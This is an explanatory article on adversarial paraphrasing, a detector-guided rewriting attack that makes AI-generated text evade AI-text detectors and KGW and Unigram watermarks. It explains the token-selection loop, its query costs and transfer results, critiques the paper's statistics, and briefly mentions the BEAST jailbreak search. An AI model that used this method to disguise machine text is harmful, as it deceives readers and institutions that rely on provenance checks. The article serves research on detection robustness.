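# Adversarial Paraphrasing: Using an AI-Text Detector to Make AI Text Look Human

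## How AI text is detected, and what plain paraphrasing does to detection

Adversarial paraphrasing rewrites AI-generated text so that AI-text detectors classify it as human writing. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, a group of five at the University of Maryland, introduced the method in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model rewrites a passage piece by piece, and at each step a detector picks, from the model's likely continuations, the one that makes the passage look most human. The method drew attention because it needs no training, runs on freely available models and produces text that also gets past detectors not used in the rewriting, including one trained to withstand paraphrasing.

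### What detectors measure

Language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws the next token according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Barack", after which the next word is almost certainly "Obama". The probability is spread over many more words after a phrase like "She opened the".

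The most direct way to build a detector is to train a classifier on many labelled examples of human and AI text. OpenAI did this for its GPT-2 models. According to *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023), it fine-tuned an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from human samples in WebText, a collection of web pages. How well such a detector works depends on its training examples. *MAGE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) widened the supply, with human texts from seven kinds of writing and machine versions from 27 language models. Its best detector recognised 98% of the machine texts and 83% of the human ones when the test material resembled the training material. On kinds of writing absent from training, it flagged most texts as machine-written, including 99% of the machine texts and 62% of the human ones. Using a small sample of the new writing, 0.1% of the data, corrected much of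 this problem. The weakness has persisted, however. In *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), five fine-tuned classifiers were close to perfect on familiar data, but all five did worse on a new domain.

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model to get the probability of each token in context. The simplest summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text well. AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) used ranks instead, colouring each word by its place in the model's list of likely next words. Most systems choose words near the top of that list so that their text sounds fluent. Human writers choose lower-ranked words more often, and in the paper's samples, words outside the top 100 appeared 2.4 times as often in human texts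 as in generated ones.

Predictability alone can mislead, since a legal notice is predictable whoever wrote it. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare the text with what else could have stood in each place:

$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the log-probability of the text's actual tokens. To get $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the detector redraws every token at random many times from the model's probabilities at that position, then takes the mean and standard deviation of the resulting log-probabilities. Human texts score near 0 and machine texts near 3. An earlier detector, DetectGPT, estimated something similar by making about a hundred slightly altered copies of the text and rescoring each. The newer method is 340 times faster.

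Watermarking begins earlier, while the model is still writing. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which other researchers call KGW, the program uses the previous token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a constant to the score of every green token before drawing the next one. Where many words would do, this tilts the choice towards green. Where only "Obama" will do, the constant is too small to matter. A detector that holds the secret key can rebuild the lists and count. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a writer ignorant of the lists should hit green about $\gamma T$ times in $T$ tokens, and

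$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

gives the excess of the actual count $G$ in standard deviations. In one passage of 36 tokens, chance predicted 9 green tokens and the detector found 28, which would happen by luck about 6 times in 100 trillion.

Because each list depends on the token before it, changing one word can affect the count twice. The new word may be red, and the detector then rebuilds the wrong list for the next word. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) presents the Unigram watermark, which uses a single green list throughout, and proves that it is twice as robust to edits. However, an outsider who collects enough output can more easily work out which words are on the list.

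### Two ways to grade a detector

All these detectors give each text a score, and the user must choose a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. One common measure of a detector's accuracy, AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The other measure, the detection rate at 1% false positives, is the share of AI texts that score above a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

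A detector can have a higher AUC than another and still catch fewer AI essays when few false accusations are allowed. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays by students and 1,000 by an AI. Detector A scores 600 of the AI essays above every student essay and scatters the other 400 evenly among the students'. Its AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Detector B scores 100 student essays above every AI essay and the other 900 below every AI essay, so its AUC is 0.90. If the university tolerates ten false accusations, 1% of the students, A catches about 604 AI essays and B catches none, because the 100 essays B scores highest are all by students.

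For this reason, Krishna, Song and colleagues recommended a fixed, low false-positive rate in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), and thought even 1% was probably too high in practice. When cheating is rare, a larger share of accusations are false. If the university received 1,000 honest essays and 50 written by an AI, a detector with a 70% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would lead to 35 correct accusations and 10 false ones.

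### Paraphrasing as an attack

Zero-shot detectors and watermarks depend on the exact choice of tokens, while trained detectors depend on habits of wording. A paraphrase changes both and keeps the meaning. Krishna and colleagues tested the effect on detection with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model of 11 billion parameters. They trained it on different English translations of the same novels, aligned paragraph by paragraph, so that it could reword and reorder whole passages. This was plain paraphrasing, in which a language model rewrites the text once without using a detector. On text from GPT-2 XL, DIPPER's strongest setting cut detection rates at 1% false positives from 70.3% to 4.6% for DetectGPT and from 100% to 57.2% for the KGW watermark. OpenAI's text classifier of the time caught only 21.6% of the same texts even before paraphrasing. As a defence, the team proposed that providers search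 a record of their models' past outputs.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, fed the paraphraser its own output, up to five times. This recursive paraphrasing reduced the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%. After paraphrasing, the AUC of zero-shot detection fell from 0.965 to 0.252, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the detector usually ranked AI text as more human than human text. Paraphrasing modestly reduced the quality of the text. Human raters gave high marks to 89% of the DIPPER rewrites for grammar or text quality, and to 70% for keeping the content.

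One response to paraphrasing is to train the detector alongside a paraphraser, as Hu and colleagues did with RADAR, using a language model for each. The paraphraser rewrites AI text and is rewarded with the detector's estimate of how likely the result is to be human-written. The detector then trains on human texts, original AI texts and the new paraphrases. The two alternate until the detector stops improving on held-out data, and only the detector is used afterward. On text paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, RADAR reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.651 for the best of six other detectors. On AI text that had not been paraphrased, it scored 0.856, slightly below the best rival's 0.904. However, AUC does not show how many AI texts RADAR catches when false alarms have to be rare.

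### What one paraphrase does now

In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi ran nine public detectors on 720 AI texts from eleven generators and 1,440 human texts. The texts came from RAID, a benchmark for detectors, and covered eight domains. They set each detector's threshold on half of the human texts and checked it on the other half. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the probabilities of two related language models, flagged 6 of 720 human texts and 531 of 720 AI texts. They then tested the same AI texts after one pass through DIPPER.

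| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, paraphrased | Detection at 1% false positives, original | Detection at 1% false positives, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |
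| Lastde (zero-shot) | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| Average log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| Average log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |

Plain paraphrasing raised AUC for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts. RADAR has the highest AUC on the original texts but misses three quarters of them at the strict threshold.

Plain paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUC while lowering its detection rate, because AUC compares the scores of every pair of AI and human texts, while the detection rate counts only the AI texts that score above a threshold. This happened with Binoculars. Before paraphrasing, 74% of the AI texts scored above the threshold, and so higher than practically every human text. Since the AUC was only 0.854, the other 26% must have outscored only about 45% of the human texts on average, which is no better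 than chance. After paraphrasing, Binoculars missed 32% of the AI texts, but by the same calculation these outscored about 80% of the human texts. Paraphrasing therefore raised the AUC by greatly increasing the scores of the most human-looking AI texts, though not enough to cross the threshold, and reduced detections by moving some of the most obvious AI texts below it.

Shill and Nandi attribute this to the paraphraser's own signature, which makes the scores of AI texts more alike. That fits their results before paraphrasing, when detection varied widely by generator. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUC was as low as 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model. Once DIPPER has rewritten everything, the original generator presumably matters less.

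Plain paraphrasing lowers detection less consistently than the table suggests. On a second collection, DetectRL, rewriting with DIPPER raised the detection rate for five of the nine detectors, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. RADAR's rate rose from 41% to 55%. Both collections are in English and date from 2024, so the rates may differ for text from newer generators.

Cheng and colleagues had found the same split a year earlier with a different paraphraser, LLaMA-3-8B. Plain paraphrasing raised the AUC but lowered the detection rate for both of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and for GLTR. Detection rates did not fall for RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT. The abstract reports gains of 8.57% and 15.03% for these two, but the results table shows RADAR going from 12.4% to 14.0% and Fast-DetectGPT from 32.3% to 32.6%, which is no real change for the second. Watermark detection fell the most in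 absolute terms, from 100% to 29.5% for KGW and from 99.9% to 60.9% for Unigram.

The gains in AUC are also questionable. The usual test compares paraphrased AI text with unaltered human text, but Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human texts too. At unchanged thresholds, Binoculars then flagged 14% of the human texts, and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. Binoculars' AUC was 0.81 when both the AI and human texts were paraphrased, lower than when neither was. Part of the apparent improvement in detecting AI authorship therefore came from detecting DIPPER's paraphrasing. Li and colleagues counted paraphrased human text as machine-made, which is defensible if the aim is to find machine wording, but much less so if a student wrote the essay and used software to polish it.

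Shill and Nandi tried eleven alterations on RAID and found 18 statistically significant gains in AUC with the usual test and none with the two-sided one. In the most extreme case, invisible characters between letters raised the AUC of the average log-probability detector from 0.752 to 0.996, and at the same threshold the detector flagged 98% of the human texts containing them. Removing the characters returned the results to normal.

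DIPPER rewrites text without regard to any detector, and Shill and Nandi limit their conclusion to that kind of rewriting. They note that paraphrasers built for evasion still succeed. Cheng and colleagues had asked in 2025 whether, if detectors such as RADAR can withstand plain paraphrasing, a single attack could defeat them and also work against other kinds of detector.

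## How the detector steers the rewriting, and what this costs in quality

In plain paraphrasing, the program draws each token according to the paraphrasing model's probabilities, so the new wording still follows patterns typical of a language model. Cheng and colleagues kept the same model and changed only how the program picks the next token.

### One step of the loop

The paraphraser is LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a freely available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Its input is the AI-written text, the rewrite so far, and an instruction to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. Two filters shorten the model's list of possible next tokens. The top-p filter keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.99, and the top-k filter keeps at most 50 of those.

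The program then adds each remaining candidate to the rewrite in turn and runs the guidance detector on the result. The detector returns a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI). If $y$ is the rewrite so far, $C$ the set of candidates and $D$ the detector's score, the program chooses

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \in C} D(y \oplus c)$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by". The winning token joins the rewrite and the loop starts again. It stops when the winner is the marker that ends the text.

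A poster by Cheng and colleagues illustrates one step with a news item about the football manager Marcelo Bielsa. The rewrite so far is "60-year-old". The filters remove candidates for the next token such as "happy", "look" and "fish", and keep "Argentine", "man" and "footballer". The poster gives no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Paraphraser's probability (invented) | AI score with the candidate added (invented) |
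|---|---|---|
| Argentine | 0.620 | 0.81 |
| man | 0.250 | 0.64 |
| footballer | 0.125 | 0.77 |

The three probabilities add up to 0.995, so the top-p filter stops there. Plain paraphrasing would produce "Argentine" about 62% of the time. The attack produces "man" every time, because "60-year-old man" has the lowest AI score. It would still choose "man" if that score were 0.76, or if the word's probability were only 0.02, as long as the word passed the filters.

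At the next step, the paraphraser computes new probabilities for the token after "60-year-old man". The original text is still part of its input, so Argentina can appear later in the sentence. But the program never goes back to change a token. It looks only one token ahead, so a choice that lowers the score now may lead to a phrase that raises it ten tokens later. The earliest choices are probably the least reliable, because a detector trained on whole passages has only two or three words to score.

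### What the attack needs

Earlier methods also used one model to steer another's writing. Cheng and colleagues cite PPLM, a 2019 method that uses a classifier to steer a language model towards a topic or sentiment. PPLM computes gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internal values would alter the classifier's output, and adjusts those values to shift the model's probabilities. Adversarial paraphrasing leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the detector's scores to pick each token. The closest precursor is BEAST, a 2024 attack from a team that included three of the same researchers. It also works without gradients, and searches token by token for strings that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. BEAST keeps several partial strings at once, whereas adversarial paraphrasing keeps one.

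Because the method doesn't use gradients, the detector and the paraphraser are each easy to replace. The detector reads text and returns a number, so it doesn't need the same vocabulary or design as the paraphraser. Cheng and colleagues used four different detectors as guides, all of them already trained, and did no training of their own.

The attack needs the paraphraser's token probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs an open model but not through a chat service that returns only finished text. It also needs a detector that will answer a very large number of queries. With up to 50 candidates per token, a rewrite of 175 tokens, the average length of the AI texts in the main test, takes up to 8,750 detector calls. A rewrite as long as the longest text, 525 tokens, would take up to 26,250.

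Each detector call also covers the whole rewrite so far, so the total amount of text to score grows with the square of the rewrite's length. A 175-token rewrite could require scoring up to 770,000 tokens, but the actual number is lower because the filters often leave far fewer than 50 candidates. A graphics processor can score all the candidates for one step together, and two workstation cards were enough to run both models.

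A commercial detector that charges for each check, or limits how many a user can make, would be impractical for guiding the rewriting. These restrictions give its owner only limited protection, because a free, unrelated detector can be used instead.

### What protects the meaning

The detector scores the rewrite without access to the original, so a faithful continuation scores no better than an unfaithful one that looks equally human. The paraphraser's token probabilities also play no part in choosing among the candidates that pass the filters. Only the instruction and the filters protect the meaning, by keeping unsuitable tokens off the candidate list.

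In the Bielsa example, "footballer" would be slightly wrong because the news item describes him as a manager. With the invented probabilities, plain paraphrasing would choose that word about one time in eight, while the attack would choose it whenever it had the lowest AI score.

The detector's influence varies with the position in the text. When the paraphraser is copying a name or a technical term, nearly all the probability may fall on one token, leaving no other candidates for the detector to score. But if many words would fit, a token with a probability of only 0.2% can pass the filters and be selected. Names therefore probably survive better than emphasis, qualifications and tone.

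The sample rewrites that Cheng and colleagues published mostly fit this expectation. The rewritten summary of research on a monkey virus kept the names of all four molecules under study. In a story about a tennis beginner, however, a woman originally felt comfortable serving and volleying after her first class, but in the rewrite she had brought both strokes to "near-mastery". A summary of a new search method originally included only the claim that experiments indicated it was effective, but in the rewrite the method would "revolutionize" its field.

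Some of the loss in quality comes from the paraphraser itself. One original text mentioned the sentencing of a man who had killed a woman in Edinburgh. The paraphrase made without the detector changed this to the upcoming trial of a man accused of murder, a worse error than any in the adversarial version.

### What perplexity can show

To measure quality, Cheng and colleagues took 100 AI texts from the MAGE collection, 100 they had generated with the KGW watermark, and 100 they had generated with the Unigram watermark. They computed perplexity on the MAGE texts with another Meta model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Perplexity averaged 15.02 for human texts, 9.28 for plain paraphrases of the AI texts, and 14.26 for adversarial paraphrases guided by RoBERTa-Large, the larger of OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors. Both kinds of paraphrase came from the same paraphraser, so the adversarial ones have higher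 perplexity because guidance from the detector led to less predictable tokens.

Before any paraphrasing, the AI texts had an average perplexity of 14.94, almost exactly the human figure, so average perplexity could not have separated them from the human texts. Plain paraphrasing made the AI texts much more predictable, and adversarial paraphrasing roughly restored their original perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that plain paraphrasing lowers perplexity because their paraphraser is a better model than those that wrote the MAGE texts. The model used to measure perplexity probably matters too, because LLaMA-3.1 is the direct successor of the paraphraser, LLaMA-3, and is likely to predict its phrasing easily.

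Perplexity also varied less across the adversarial paraphrases (standard deviation 4.97) than across the human texts (7.71). Average perplexity depended somewhat on the guiding detector, and with MAGE it rose to 17.11, above the human average. These figures are weak evidence about quality, because a smooth sentence with a false claim can have low perplexity, and a garbled one usually has high perplexity.

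### What GPT-4o's ratings can show

The more informative test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no human raters, to compare each rewrite with its original and rate it from 1 to 5. Cheng and colleagues' "quality" rating measures how closely the rewrite keeps the original's meaning. A 5 means that only the wording or structure differs, a 4 means that minor factual details differ, and a 3 means that important details differ. On average, 87% of the adversarial paraphrases received a 4 or 5, compared with 93% of the plain ones.

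The table gives the mean rating for each set of texts, with the share rated 4 or 5 in brackets. MAGE is the name of both a collection of texts and a detector trained on it.

| Rewriting | MAGE texts | KGW-watermarked texts | Unigram-watermarked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.71 (92%) | 4.72 (92%) | 4.71 (95%) |
| Guided by MAGE | 4.54 (88%) | 4.63 (94%) | 4.41 (85%) |
| Guided by RoBERTa-Base | 4.54 (95%) | 4.41 (86%) | 4.39 (86%) |
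| Guided by RoBERTa-Large | 4.48 (85%) | 4.46 (86%) | 4.71 (93%) |
| Guided by RADAR | 4.45 (85%) | 4.24 (79%) | 4.21 (82%) |

Adversarial paraphrasing has the lower mean in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception, RoBERTa-Large on the Unigram texts, looks like a misprint. The paper gives a mean of 4.71 and a standard deviation of 4.45, but a standard deviation that large is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The intended values may be a mean of 4.45 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

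Cheng and colleagues nevertheless write that the difference between plain and adversarial paraphrases is not statistically significant, citing the error bars in their chart. Those bars show standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary between texts. Judging whether two averages differ requires the standard error, which for 100 texts is a tenth as large.

For the MAGE texts with RoBERTa-Large as the guide, the paper gives enough detail to run an approximate test. Of the 100 adversarial paraphrases, 64 received a 5, 21 a 4, 14 a 3 and one a 2. The plain paraphrases received 76, 17, 7 and none. The means are 4.48 and 4.69, the standard deviations 0.77 and 0.60, and

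$$z = \frac{4.69 - 4.48}{\sqrt{(0.60^2 + 0.77^2)/100}} \approx 2.2$$

If the two methods preserved meaning equally well, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time, which is significant by the usual 5% standard. The paper reports or implies three different means for the plain paraphrases of these texts (4.69, 4.71 and 4.75). The gap is calculated from the lowest, so either of the others would make it wider.

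The test is rough because it treats the two groups as unrelated, although both contain rewrites of the same 100 texts. A better test would compare the two rewrites of each text, and would probably detect smaller differences. But with RADAR as the guide, even the rough test gives a $z$ of about 4 on each of the watermarked sets, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The loss of meaning is therefore modest on this scale. Two rounds of plain paraphrasing brought the mean on the MAGE texts down to 4.47 and three rounds to 4.26, so the attack guided by RoBERTa-Large loses about as much meaning as two rounds of plain paraphrasing. A user would notice the number of bad rewrites, though, since 15 of the 100 adversarial paraphrases had important details wrong or worse, compared with seven of the plain ones.

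GPT-4o may also have scored the rewrites too highly. It gave a 5 to both the tennis story and the search-method summary, despite the exaggerations. It also gave a 5 to a rewrite of an article that quoted an actor, though the rewrite kept the quotation marks while changing his words and adding a remark about "closure" that he had not made. The plain paraphrase altered the quotation too and received the same score. Altering a quotation would be a serious error for a journalist or a student quoting sources.

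In a separate test, GPT-4o compared a plain paraphrase with an adversarial one and chose the better of the two or declared a tie. Plain paraphrases won less than half the time in most cases, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that the attack reduces quality only slightly. But because ties were allowed, plain paraphrases could win less than half the time and still win more often than they lost, for instance with 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses. GPT-4o also did not see the original text, so it could prefer a fluent paraphrase that had changed the facts.

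### Other measurements of lost meaning

The poster by Cheng and colleagues also compares sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Adversarial paraphrases were slightly less similar to their originals than plain paraphrases were. The team considered this acceptable because similarity varied so much between samples, but the average was lower despite that variation.

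Embeddings can also miss serious errors. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different embedding model on a sentence about a vaccine that worked in adults but not in children. Swapping "adults" and "children" reversed the meaning but lowered the similarity only from 1 to 0.994. BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token in context, fell to 0.934.

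Wang and colleagues used BERTScore to compare several attacks on 1,600 AI texts from MAGE. Plain paraphrases averaged 0.854 and adversarial ones 0.826, below the 0.85 that the team required for preserved meaning. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since the team chose it so that ordinary paraphrases would pass. On three other collections, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.004. A language model using the same five-point scale as GPT-4o rated plain paraphrases of 300 of the MAGE texts at 4.96 and adversarial ones at 4.94.

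The small losses that Wang and colleagues measured probably understate how much the original attack changes a text's meaning, because they tested a much weaker version. Their program had a different paraphraser, Qwen3-4B, write four complete paraphrases of each text without any influence from the detector, then used detector scores to choose one. In the original attack, the detector selects every token from as many as 50 candidates, so it has many more chances to pull the text away from its source.

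## How far the attack carries over to other detectors and to watermarks

Someone who rewrites a text to avoid detection usually doesn't know which detector will check it. Cheng and colleagues call this the deployed detector. Their main claim is that the attack works even when the deployed detector is unrelated to the guidance detector.

For the main test, the researchers drew 2,000 AI texts and 2,000 human texts at random from MAGE, nearly all 100 to 500 tokens long. The watermark tests needed separate texts, because a model can add a watermark only while it is writing. The researchers gave LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct the first 20 words of each AI text and had it continue the text twice, once with the KGW watermark and once with Unigram. The KGW texts averaged 269 tokens and the Unigram texts 319.

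Eight detectors then checked the texts. Four are trained detectors (OpenAI's two RoBERTa models, MAGE and RADAR), and each of these also served in turn as the guide. Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR are zero-shot detectors, and the other two test for the watermarks. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Deployed detector | Untouched | Plain paraphrase | Adversarial, guided by RoBERTa-Large |
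|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

### What the headline figure averages

According to the abstract, the attack guided by RoBERTa-Large reduces detection by 87.88% on average. Cheng and colleagues calculate each detector's fall as a percentage of its starting rate, then average the eight percentages. RADAR's fall from 12.4% to 4.4% therefore counts as 64%, almost as much as Unigram's 71%, although Unigram's rate fell by 70 percentage points and RADAR's by only 8. The average also includes RoBERTa-Large's own fall to zero, which is not transfer. Without it, the mean is 86%.

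The average detection rate is easier to interpret. It was 47% for untouched texts, 28% after plain paraphrasing and 8% after the attack.

Even before the attack, five of the eight detectors caught only 12% to 32% of the AI texts at this threshold. Only MAGE and the two watermark tests were strong, and MAGE had an advantage because the test texts came from the collection used to train it. After the attack, these three still caught between 13% and 29% of the AI texts.

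RADAR detected only about 248 of the 2,000 untouched AI texts and about 88 after the attack. That is a large relative fall, but its AUC was 0.77 both times, so the attack had not worsened its overall ranking of AI and human texts. RADAR's AUC rose to 0.83 when RoBERTa-Base was the guide and to 0.81 when MAGE was. Even when RADAR itself was the guide, its AUC fell only to 0.72.

In the version published at NeurIPS, the abstract's figures for the effect of plain paraphrasing on RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT still do not match the results table, though the abstract's figures for the attack on these two detectors do.

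### Changing the guide

Cheng and colleagues ran the attack with each of the four trained detectors as the guide. These are the resulting detection rates at 1% false positives for the texts without watermarks:

| Deployed detector | Guide: RoBERTa-Large | Guide: RoBERTa-Base | Guide: MAGE | Guide: RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
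| MAGE | 14.2% | 29.1% | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| RADAR | 4.4% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| GLTR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The most convincing result is that the attack left a lower detection rate than plain paraphrasing did in all 32 combinations of guide and deployed detector, including the watermark tests. This held even against plain paraphrasing repeated three times.

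The paper's title calls the attack "universal", which is fair if it means that detection always falls, but some AI texts are still detected. With RoBERTa-Base as the guide, MAGE caught 29% of the AI texts, more than six times as many as when MAGE was the guide. An attacker who happens to choose the same detector as the university has a clear advantage, at least against MAGE.

The choice of guide made almost no difference to Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, which caught practically nothing in any version.

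### Watermarks

Any rewriting that replaces enough tokens weakens a watermark, even without guidance from a detector. Measuring the effect of the guidance therefore requires comparing guided with unguided paraphrasing.

In a second KGW test, on 2,000 texts from an older model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Cheng and colleagues compared their method with watermark stealing, which Jovanović, Staab and Vechev introduced in 2024. This attack learns a model's watermark pattern from its output, then uses the pattern to remove the watermark from other texts. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives for both tests.

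| Rewriting | KGW, main test | Unigram, main test | KGW, LLaMA-2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Plain, once | 29.5% | 60.9% | 54.9% |
| Plain, twice | 18.1% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| Plain, three times | 15.5% | 42.4% | 45.5% |
| Adversarial, guided by RoBERTa-Large | 13.1% | 29.4% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial, guided by RADAR | 11.7% | 29.1% | 4.5% |
| Watermark stealing, better of two versions | not tested | not tested | 16.1% |

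In the main KGW test, guidance added little to plain paraphrasing. One plain paraphrase lowered the detection rate by 70 points, and guidance from RoBERTa-Large lowered it by another 16, but three rounds of plain paraphrasing did nearly as well as the guided paraphrase. Guidance helped more against Unigram, where it lowered the detection rate by a further 31 points and clearly beat three rounds of plain paraphrasing. Unigram probably withstands plain paraphrasing better because its single green list makes it more robust to edits.

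Guidance mattered much more in the LLaMA-2 test. Plain paraphrasing left more than half of the texts detectable, and a second and third round barely helped, but the attack guided by RADAR cut the detection rate to 4.5%. Both tests used the KGW scheme, so how much of a watermark survives paraphrasing evidently also depends on the generating model, the watermark's settings or the texts. The team copied the settings for the LLaMA-2 test from the watermark-stealing study.

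The better version of watermark stealing left 16.1% of the texts detectable. Adversarial paraphrasing left fewer with each of the four guides (4.5% to 13.2%), even though it uses no information about the watermark. GPT-4o also rated the adversarial paraphrases higher for preserving meaning, with means of 4.40 to 4.84, against 4.28 for the better-rated version of watermark stealing. Measured by AUC, however, watermark stealing (0.67) weakened detection more than adversarial paraphrasing did with three of the four guides. Only guidance from RADAR produced a lower AUC (0.62). The comparison may also favour adversarial paraphrasing because its usual paraphraser, LLaMA-3-8B, is newer than the models used for watermark stealing, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

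None of the attacks removed the watermark completely. After the attack guided by RoBERTa-Large, the AUC in the main test was still 0.77 for KGW and 0.83 for Unigram, so the rewritten texts contained more green tokens than human texts usually do. Whether a detector can use such a weak trace depends on the length of the text. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 55% of the tokens in a rewritten text are green. In a text of 200 tokens, that is 110 green tokens where chance predicts 100, and the excess in standard deviations is

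$$z = \frac{110 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 1.4$$

About 8% of human texts would score this high. The detector would not flag the text, because a threshold of 1% false positives requires a $z$ of about 2.3. In a text of 2,000 tokens with the same share of green tokens, 1,100 are green, compared with 1,000 expected by chance. The excess is ten times as large but the denominator is only about three times as large, so $z$ rises to 4.5. About four in a million human texts would score that high.

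The watermarked texts in the main test had at most 602 tokens, so the low detection rates apply to short essays and articles. A watermark might still be detectable in a longer rewritten text, such as a thesis chapter, if the paraphraser leaves a similar share of green tokens throughout. Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

Adversarial Paraphrasing also did not test SynthID-Text, the Google watermark that Dathathri and colleagues described in 2024. SynthID-Text uses a different procedure, tournament sampling, to favour certain tokens. Rewriting presumably weakens this watermark too, since it also depends on the choice of tokens, but the rates for KGW and Unigram can't show by how much.

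### Why the attack transfers

Cheng and colleagues argue that a good detector must learn what human writing looks like to avoid false positives. If all good detectors learn much the same patterns, text that matches one detector's patterns will also match the others'.

Some of the team's own results are hard to reconcile with this explanation, which implies that a more accurate detector should make a better guide. MAGE was by far the most accurate of the four guides, with an AUC of 0.975 on untouched text, and RoBERTa-Base was the least accurate, at 0.745. Yet on the four deployed detectors that never served as guides (Fast-DetectGPT, GLTR and the two watermark tests), the mean relative fall was between 87% and 89% whichever guide the team used.

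The attack can also make AI text score as more human than human writing does. A detector's AUC would be 0.5 if the rewritten texts matched human writing, and it falls below 0.5 when the detector tends to rate them as more human. When RoBERTa-Large was both guide and deployed detector, its AUC was 0.147. Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR were below 0.5 with every guide, and with MAGE as the guide their AUCs were 0.30 and 0.34. In principle, a detector could flag texts that seem too human, but the AUC doesn't show how many it could catch without accusing people whose own writing scores that way.

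A simpler explanation is that less predictable words are enough to fool zero-shot detectors, which measure this kind of predictability. The attack chooses unlikely words far more often than plain paraphrasing does. If that is the main reason these detectors fail, then which detector guides the attack should make little difference, as was the case when the attack was tested against Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR.

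Two later studies offer similar evidence. *TempParaphraser* (2025) reports that detectors become significantly less accurate when the temperature is raised, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over likely and unlikely tokens. In *EASE*, Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature also lowered AUC. They then tried adding random noise, which carries no information about human writing, to the model's scores for its leading candidates. More noise generally meant a lower AUC across eight detectors, including the four trained detectors that Cheng and colleagues used as guides. However, both changes also raised perplexity, and in this experiment they were applied when the text was first generated, not when it was paraphrased.

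Unpredictability alone doesn't fully explain the results either. Texts guided by RoBERTa-Large and by RADAR had the same average perplexity, but Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.34 on the RoBERTa-Large texts and 0.45 on the RADAR texts. MAGE and RADAR were also each most vulnerable when they were the guide, which would be surprising if any unlikely word were enough to evade detection.

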